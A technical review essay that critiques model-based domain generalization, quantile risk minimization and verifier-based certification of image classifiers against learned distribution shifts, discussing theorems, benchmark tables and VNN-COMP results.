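The default values are $\eta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.025$. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the divergence on a batch is 0.225. The update then raises $\lambda$ to $1+0.05\times(0.225-0.025)=1.01$. If the divergence stayed at that level for a thousand batches, $\lambda$ would climb to 11 and the penalty would dominate most classification losses. Once the divergence drops to 0.005, each batch lowers $\lambda$ by 0.001.

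### What the theorem leaves out

The main theorem compares $P^\star$, the lowest loss that any exactly G-invariant classifier can reach, with $D^\star$, the value of the dual problem when one solves it with a neural network, $N$ samples and the training domains alone. With high probability,

$$|P^\star-D^\star|\ \le\ L\gamma\ +\ \epsilon k\left(1+\|\lambda^\star\|_{L^1}\right)\ +\ \mathcal{O}\left(\sqrt{\log N/N}\right)$$

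The $L\gamma$ term accounts for the loss added by the margin, where $L$ is the rate at which the best loss changes as $\gamma$ grows. The middle term depends on $\epsilon$, which here measures how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary function. It also contains a constant $k$ and the total size of the best multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem. The last term shrinks as the number of samples grows.

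No term in the bound measures how well the training domains cover the unseen ones. The bound would look the same even if one trained on a single hospital, which is suspicious for a theorem about unseen domains.

The explanation is a step in the appendix proof. The proof compares $w_{\text{all}}$, the best weights under the constraints for every domain, with $w_{\text{train}}$, the best weights under the constraints for the training domains. At the optimum the constraint terms drop out, and the proof then uses the inequality $R(w_{\text{all}})\le R(w_{\text{train}})$, which it justifies by the optimality of the two solutions. But $w_{\text{all}}$ is optimal only among weights that satisfy every constraint, and $w_{\text{train}}$ may well have the lower loss because it has fewer constraints to meet. The inequality does follow if $w_{\text{train}}$ also satisfies the constraint in the unseen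 domains. The paper doesn't list this condition as an assumption, and it is more or less what a user would want the theorem to establish.

The inequality can still hold under covariate shift, where a given picture has the same label probabilities in every domain. If $G$ is also reversible, the best possible classifier is already G-invariant, so the extra constraints don't raise the optimal loss. Even then, the theorem would imply only that two optimal losses are close, and would not bound the trained network's error in a new hospital.

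Another difference between theory and practice is that the theorem takes the true $G$ as given, while the experiments learn it from the training domains with MUNIT, the image-translation network used in the 2020 paper. MUNIT learns to reconstruct the pooled training pictures, so it learns the variation within that pool. If all the training hospitals use similar scanners, $G$ is unlikely to capture the effects of a very different scanner. Pappas and his two coauthors acknowledge that a learned $G$ can't be expected to cover everything in the unseen domains, and they rely on the experiments to support their approach.

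### Results on tissue, satellite images, drawings and digits

The most impressive result is on Camelyon17, the collection of tissue images from different hospitals. The dataset is part of *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real use. MBDG correctly classified 94.8% of images from the unseen hospital, against 73.3% for ERM. Its accuracy also varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points against 9.9. The baseline scores come from the published WILDS results, and MBDG used the same network and grid of settings, so the comparison looks fair.

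Pappas and his coauthors credit the gain to the way $G$ varies colour and brightness, which is plausible because staining differs so much between laboratories. To check whether $G$ needed to be learned, they kept the algorithm and replaced $G$ with five standard sets of distortions, including random changes of colour and of brightness and contrast. These also did well, but the learned $G$ did best.

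In FMoW, another WILDS dataset, a classifier identifies land use in satellite images. MBDG reached 52.3% on it and ERM 51.3%. The gain is too small to mean much. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* reports that minor changes to the training settings raise the FMoW baseline by a relatively large margin.

PACS has four domains: art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. The authors trained on three at a time and tested on the fourth:

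| Test domain | ERM | Best baseline for that domain | MBDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 83.2 | 85.9 | 80.6 |
| Cartoon | 76.8 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| Photo | 97.2 | 97.2 | 97.0 |
| Sketch | 74.8 | 78.6 | 85.2 |
| Average | 83.0 | 83.7 | 85.6 |

The bottom row shows the best average of any single baseline. MBDG's lead comes entirely from sketches. Over the other three domains, it averages 85.6% and ERM averages 85.7%.

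"Model-Based Domain Generalization" reports MBDG's 85.6% on PACS as the best known result, but that ranking depends on how the settings are chosen. The paper held out one training domain at a time and kept the settings that did best on it. Eastwood and colleagues report 85.5% for ERM with settings chosen on images set aside from the training domains. MBDG might also have gained from that rule, so the figures don't show that the methods are equal, but the choice of rule can produce a two-point lead. On VLCS, another four-domain benchmark, MBDG averaged 77.9%, below the 78.7% of CORAL, an older method that aligns the statistics of features across domains.

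ColoredMNIST differs from the other datasets because its concept shift breaks the paper's assumptions. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the link between colour and label reverses in one of the three domains. Shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every domain, so a classifier that ignores colour can be expected to score 75% at best. MBDG averaged 68.5%, and the best baseline averaged 40.7%. This 27.8-point gap is presumably the "up to 30 percentage points" in the abstract. The method works here because the learned $G$ turns a red 5 into a green 5, and a classifier that must treat both alike can't rely on colour.

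The authors also tested reduced and altered versions of the algorithm:

| Version | Average | Reversed domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 36.7 | 10.0 |
| ERM on original and generated pictures | 48.3 | 22.5 |
| Penalty with a fixed multiplier | 58.1 | 27.2 |
| MBDG, with generated pictures added to the loss | 59.0 | 33.2 |
| MBDG | 68.5 | 63.5 |

They conclude that adjusting the multiplier during training gains ten points over fixing it. But in the pseudocode, the fixed-multiplier version also adds the classification loss on generated pictures, which MBDG leaves out. Adding that loss alone lowers MBDG from 68.5% to 59.0%. When both versions include it, the adjustable multiplier gains only 0.9 points on average, though it gains six on the reversed domain. It isn't clear why the extra loss does so much harm.

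The baselines on this dataset were also weaker than they needed to be. Eastwood and colleagues started several of them from a network already given some ordinary training. On the reversed domain, IRM, which looks for features with a stable relation to the label, reached 69.7%, and V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between domains, reached 71.6%. Both beat MBDG's 63.5%, and neither needs an image generator. The networks and tuning differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but the results remove most of the reason to see ColoredMNIST as a special success for $G$.

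### How the Camelyon17 result has aged

Later scores on Camelyon17 confirm that MBDG does well there, but make its lead look less remarkable. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, a list of published scores, has MBDG at 93.3%, a little under the original figure, and ERM with targeted augmentation at 92.1%. Targeted augmentation varies by hand only the features that shouldn't matter, such as stain colour. Someone who knows that stains differ between hospitals can apparently get most of the benefit without learning $G$.

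ERM may have been better than 73.3% suggests. Wizwand's *Classification on Camelyon17 (test)* lists tuned ERM at 90.2% in a 2023 entry and ERM at 70.3% in a 2022 entry. If the tuning used no data from the test hospital, it would account for about 17 of MBDG's 21.5 points. A swing of that size fits the wide spread between ERM runs in the original table, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had warned about this kind of variation.

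Large pretrained models have since passed all of these. Wizwand's *Tile-level classification on WILDS-CAM17* lists UNI, a model pretrained on tissue images, at 98.3% in April 2025, and Virchow, another such model, at 97.1%. These are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on healthy and cancerous tissue. A model can also match MBDG without pretraining on tissue. Wizwand's *Tile-level classification on WILDS (test)* lists one pretrained on ordinary photographs at 93.4%. If a model was pretrained on slides from many laboratories, they probably included stains like the test hospital's, so the hospital is less of an "unseen domain" for it than for the models of 2021, though this hardly matters to a hospital choosing a tool.

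### From the worst domain to most domains

Pappas, Robey and Hassani moved away from the worst case within a year. With Cian Eastwood, Bernhard Schölkopf and others, they argued that preparing for the worst domain makes a classifier too cautious, since that domain may be very unlikely. They also criticised methods that assume a particular kind of shift, citing the 2021 paper as one that assumes covariate shift. They wrote that such assumptions are "both difficult to justify and impossible to test" in real settings.

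Their alternative drops $G$ and assumes that training and test domains are random draws from one distribution of domains, $\mathbb{Q}$. One then picks a probability $\alpha$ and looks for the classifier with the lowest loss level $t$ that holds in at least that share of domains:

$$\min_{f,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{e\sim\mathbb{Q}}\left\{R^e(f)\le t\right\}\ge\alpha$$

$R^e(f)$ is the average loss in domain $e$. Setting $\alpha=1$ recovers the worst case, and $\alpha=0.5$ gives the median domain. Eastwood and colleagues call this approach quantile risk minimisation, and note that control theorists have long replaced worst-case requirements with high-probability ones for similar reasons.

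The algorithm, EQRM, computes the loss in each training domain, fits a smooth curve to those few losses, finds the curve's $\alpha$-quantile and adjusts the weights to lower it. Suppose a classifier has losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 in five hospitals. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.23, so with a bell curve the 90% quantile is $0.4+1.28\times0.23\approx0.70$. A second classifier has a loss of 0.5 in all five. ERM selects the first because its average loss is lower, while EQRM with $\alpha=0.9$ selects the second. At $\alpha=0.99$ the first classifier's quantile is about 0.95, higher than any of its five losses, because the curve assigns some probability to hospitals worse than those in the sample.

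The accompanying theorem includes the term that the 2021 bound lacked. The estimated quantile can differ from the true one because of an error in the loss, which vanishes as the number of samples per domain grows, and an error in $\alpha$, which vanishes only as the number of domains grows.

Two datasets with many domains gave the method a proper test. In iWildCam, a classifier identifies 182 animal species in pictures from camera traps, and each camera is a domain. There are 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing. Lower losses are better:

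| | Mean loss | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

On OGB-MolPCBA, a set of molecules with more than 40,000 test domains, EQRM with $\alpha=0.99$ cut the worst loss from 16.04 to 7.16, with an expected slight rise in the mean from 0.051 to 0.053. Only the comparison with ERM is much use, because the molecule table's rows for two rival methods exactly match the camera-trap quantiles, which is evidently a copying error.

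The lower mean on iWildCam is more surprising, because ERM is designed to optimize the mean. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that WILDS test domains are harder than the training domains. If they are harder, the test cameras aren't random draws from the same distribution as the training cameras, and $\alpha$ no longer has its exact meaning on a benchmark the paper uses.

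They accept that the assumption rarely holds in practice, since hospitals share funders and suppliers, and propose collecting data in a way that brings it closer to holding. For example, one could pick 100 American hospitals at random, train on their labelled data with the desired $\alpha$, and deploy the classifier in all the others, where it should succeed in roughly a fraction $\alpha$ of them. Collecting those labels would be expensive. The usual benchmarks can't replace them, because the five DomainBed datasets in the paper have only four or six domains each, too few to compare 90% quantiles meaningfully.

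## Can robustness to such shifts be proved?

Accuracy on test images can't rule out failure at an untested amount of snow. Certified robustness is a proof that a classifier gives the right label for every input in a stated set, even an infinite one. By 2022 researchers could produce such proofs, but mostly for sets that a short formula describes, such as all images within a small pixel distance of a given one. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022), which Pappas and his coauthors presented at SaTML in 2023, instead defines the set with a learned generator.

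### What the proof has to show

The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), made up of three networks trained on pairs of pictures, an original and an altered version. The encoder takes both pictures and summarises the change in a code of eight numbers. The decoder rebuilds the altered picture from the original and the code. The prior network takes only the original and predicts which codes are likely, giving a mean $\mu(x)$ and a spread $\sigma(x)$ for each of the eight numbers. After training, one can generate a plausible altered picture without the encoder by drawing a code from the prior and passing it to the decoder with the original. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had already proposed this use of CVAEs and shown that under favourable conditions the generated pictures approximate the true shift.

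For a picture $x$, the set to certify is

$$S(x)=\{\,G(x,\ \mu(x)+z\,\sigma(x))\ :\ \|z\|\le\delta\,\}$$

Here $z$ is the setting, which the 2020 paper called $\delta$, and $\delta$ is now a radius. The goal is to prove that the classifier correctly labels every picture in $S(x)$.

To prove it, Wu and colleagues feed the decoder's output into the classifier and treat the two as one network. The original picture stays fixed, so only the eight numbers in $z$ vary. A program called a verifier looks for a $z$ within the radius at which some wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. The claim is proved if the verifier shows that no such $z$ exists.

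### Why sigmoids get in the way

Most units in these networks are ReLUs, which pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero. A ReLU's graph is a straight line on each side of zero, so a verifier can split the problem into two simpler ones, assuming a positive input in one and a negative input in the other. Verifiers keep splitting wherever the answer is still undecided, a procedure called branch and bound.

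The generator's last layer instead uses the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, to turn any number into a brightness between 0 and 1. It applies one sigmoid per pixel value, or 784 for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a picture from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A sigmoid is curved, so it can't be split into straight pieces.

Existing verifiers therefore enclosed the curve between two straight lines and checked the whole region between them. This is safe because a classifier that is right for the whole region is also right on the curve. But the region contains many points off the curve, and the verifier may use a false value for every pixel at once. It can then report a misclassified picture that the generator could never produce. The proof fails even though the classifier may have no fault, and more computing time doesn't help much because the enclosure is fixed from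 the start.

### Refining only where a false counterexample appears

Wu and colleagues borrowed counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), an established technique for checking hardware and software. It works as follows:

1. Enclose every sigmoid between two straight lines.
2. Ask the verifier for a proof. If it finds one, stop.
3. Otherwise, take the counterexample it returns and compare the output assumed for each sigmoid with the true output.
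4. If they all agree, the counterexample is real and the classifier fails. If some disagree, tighten the bounds there to exclude the false point, and return to step 2.

Suppose that the input to one sigmoid lies between −2 and 2. The initial lines both have slope 0.105, the slope of the curve at either end. At input 1 the lower line is at 0.434 and the upper line at 0.776, so the verifier may assume an output of 0.6. The true output is 0.731. The method adds a lower bound with a bend at that point:

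$$h(x)=0.731+\begin{cases}0.25\,(x-1) & \text{if } x\le 1\\ 0.1497\,(x-1) & \text{if } x>1\end{cases}$$

At input 1 the output must now be at least 0.731, which excludes 0.6. The new bound also stays below the curve, so it excludes no point on the curve. To the left of the bend, the curve can't fall faster than the line as the input decreases, because a sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. To the right, the line runs to the curve's end at (2, 0.881) and the curve bulges above it. Rounding the right-hand slope to 0.150 would make the line end just above the curve, and the proof would be invalid.

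The left slope of 0.25 is a simplification for this example. The paper's formula gives about 0.40, which is looser but doesn't require a search. The old lower line also still applies, and it's the tighter of the two for inputs below about −1.

The bend is necessary because no straight line through (1, 0.731) stays below the curve on both sides. A better-placed straight line could have excluded 0.6, but no straight line could exclude a false output of 0.70 at the same input. Wu and colleagues prove that two pieces are always enough. However, the verifier must then treat inputs below and above 1 as separate cases, as it does for a ReLU. To limit the number of cases, the method adds at most 30 bends in the first round and doubles the limit in each later one.

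### How far the certificates reach

Wu and colleagues built the method on Marabou, an open-source verifier that some of them had helped to develop. For each of the first 100 correctly classified test pictures, they raised $\delta$ in steps of 0.02 until the verifier could no longer give a proof within 20 minutes. They tried ten pairs of generator and classifier, with shear (a slant) on MNIST and fog on CIFAR-10. The first pair for each dataset gave these mean radii and times:

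| | Straight bounds only | With branch and bound | With refinement too | Time without refinement | Time with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shear | 0.104 | 0.139 | 0.157 | 7.8 s | 84.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 0.219 | 0.273 | 0.287 | 33.5 s | 140.8 s |

Refinement raised the mean radius for all ten pairs, but only by 0.006 to 0.018, which is less than one step of the search. It also took 2 to 18 times as long, partly because larger radii are harder to prove. The abstract's claim that the method "significantly outperforms existing methods" seems too strong for the results in this table.

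Refining selectively looks better than refining everywhere. When Wu and colleagues bounded every sigmoid with two or three pieces from the start, the mean radius on MNIST was smaller than with no refinement for five of the six pairs.

The method did much better on an older kind of problem, proving that classifiers containing sigmoids are robust to small pixel changes. On the 9×100 benchmark network, refinement raised the number of proofs from 57 to 96. On another set of 35 such problems, from a 2021 competition, the leading verifier α,β-CROWN had solved 29, and refinement solved one of the remaining six. The benefit evidently depends a lot on the network and the initial verifier.

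They also counted how many of 100 pictures they could certify at fixed radii, using classifiers with ordinary training (ERM):

| | $\delta=0.1$ | $\delta=0.2$ | $\delta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST, blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
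| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Certificates fail much sooner under changes of shape than under changes of light. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers could use such a table to find weak spots and retrain. However, an uncertified picture isn't always misclassified, because the verifier may have run out of time.

### Does robust training help?

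For shear on MNIST, they compared four ways of training the same classifier. In the table below, "Generated" means accuracy on pictures from the generator. The last two columns give the share of 500 correctly classified pictures that they could certify.

| Training | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, generated | Certified, $\delta=0.05$ | Certified, $\delta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.9 | 71.6 | 73.2 | 62.4 |
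| IRM | 97.8 | 78.7 | 91.4 | 37.0 |
| Adversarial training | 97.0 | 79.5 | 91.0 | 73.8 |
| MDA | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 86.6 |

MDA, which trains on pictures from a model of natural variation, easily beats the other methods and lowers normal accuracy by less than a point. This is good evidence that knowing the kind of change in advance helps. The result is less surprising if MDA trained on pictures from the same generator that later defined the test, which seems likely. The name MDA is also misleading, because the settings in the appendix include ten steps of gradient search, a method the 2020 paper called MAT.

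IRM and adversarial training differ by less than a point in accuracy on generated pictures, and by less than a point in certified share at radius 0.05. At radius 0.1, however, adversarial training's certified share is almost 37 points higher. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor stand-in for robustness and that evaluations should include verification. I would be careful with the exact gaps, because the ERM figure of 62.4% is well below the 76% in the earlier table, which used the same generator and classifier designs.

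### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers only pictures that the generator can make. If the generator never learned heavy fog, a proof for every code within the radius doesn't cover heavy fog. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the conditions under which CVAEs capture a shift may not hold in practice. They made their own shifts with software adapted from ImageNet-C. A CVAE for real weather would need photographs of the same street in different conditions, which they concede may be costly. MUNIT, the generator in the earlier papers, didn't need paired photographs.

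The radius is also hard to interpret. It is measured in standard deviations of the prior, not degrees of slant or metres of visibility, so a radius of 0.1 for fog can't be compared with 0.1 for rotation. The set is centred on the prior's average code, which corresponds to a typically altered picture. For shear, the training pictures all had a slant of strength 0.2 to 1.0, so a small set around the average probably leaves out the upright digit as well as the most slanted ones.

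How much variation a given radius includes depends on how many numbers in the code control the slant. If only one does, a radius of 0.1 covers about 8% of the slants drawn from the prior, and 0.5 covers about 38%. If all eight matter, the share is far smaller. Even if each can vary by 0.5 separately, only about one in 2,000 codes drawn from the prior falls inside the set.

The networks are small too. The larger CIFAR-10 classifier has two convolutional layers with three filters each and roughly 4,000 to 5,000 weights, whereas ordinary image classifiers have millions. Wu and colleagues attributed the small size to the limits of existing verifiers, and they expected verifiers to improve quickly.

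They address doubts about the generator by having people inspect the counterexamples. When a proof fails on a real counterexample, the verifier returns a specific code, which anyone can run through the generator to see the picture. The classifier is at fault if the picture is realistic, and the generator if it is garbled. They compare this to industry, where verification teams keep revising specifications together with product teams. This is a sensible way to work, but it helps least when a proof succeeds, which is where the doubt is greatest. A successful proof produces no picture to inspect, so nobody will notice that a generator leaves out the dangerous conditions unless somebody checks its range separately.

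### Certifying average accuracy instead

In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) instead certify a classifier's accuracy over a whole shifted distribution. They measure the shift by its Wasserstein distance $\epsilon$, the smallest average change that turns the old distribution into the new one, so some pictures may change a lot if others change little.

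Their method applies a random change, say of colour, to each picture before classifying it. Two similar pictures then produce nearly the same mixture of randomised versions, so the expected accuracy on them can't differ much. If the random settings follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the accuracy on the old and new distributions differs by at most

$$\psi(\epsilon)=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

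where erf is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. Suppose the randomised classifier is right 90% of the time and the average shift is $0.2s$. Then $\psi$ is about 0.08, and accuracy stays at or above roughly 82%.

This works for a network of any size and needs only one random sample per picture. The distance is also easier to interpret, since raising the red setting by 1 doubles the red values before rescaling. But the bound doesn't guarantee anything about a particular stop sign, while Wu and colleagues give a guarantee for each certified picture. The bound also requires that making two changes in a row has the same effect as making one change with their settings added together. Kumar and colleagues define their changes to colour, hue, and brightness with saturation so that they meet this condition, but a learned model of snow generally wouldn't.

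### The competition benchmark

The Marabou team turned the shear experiment into a benchmark for VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Each of its 72 problems joins a generator to an MNIST classifier and asks for a proof or a counterexample. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report how many each verifier solved:

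| Verifier | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 71 | 72 |
| CORA | 71 | 72 |
| PyRAT | 71 | 71 |
| NeuralSAT | – | 72 |
| Marabou | 69 | – |
| NNV | 56 | 54 |

The problems weren't identical in the two years, since verifiers found eight real counterexamples in 2024 but only seven in 2025, when they solved every problem. The rise from 71 to 72 therefore may not mean progress. The benchmark has become too easy to separate the best verifiers, which is a good sign for the field, but it covers only one shift on small pictures of digits.

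By 2024, α,β-CROWN included GenBaB, which extends branch and bound from ReLUs to curved functions such as sigmoids. α,β-CROWN solved two more problems than Marabou, but this doesn't show that GenBaB beats counterexample-guided refinement. CORA and PyRAT did equally well with other techniques, and α,β-CROWN ran on a graphics processor while Marabou ran on ordinary processors. Marabou's entry cites Wu and colleagues for how it handles non-linear functions, but Brix and colleagues don't specify whether Marabou used the refinement loop on these problems.

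Verifiers have also moved to larger networks, as Wu and colleagues had hoped. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 129 of 200 problems on CIFAR-100 classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights. Those problems concern small pixel changes, not learned shifts. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, states its changes in physical units, but they are tiny, such as a camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre.

A certificate also depends on the verifier having no bugs. In 2024 Brix and colleagues recorded 403 Marabou answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. All but one came from a benchmark on sentences, and none came from the shear problems. On a separate set of vision networks, the optimiser that Marabou relied on could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected. Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring verifiers to output their proofs as a long-term goal.
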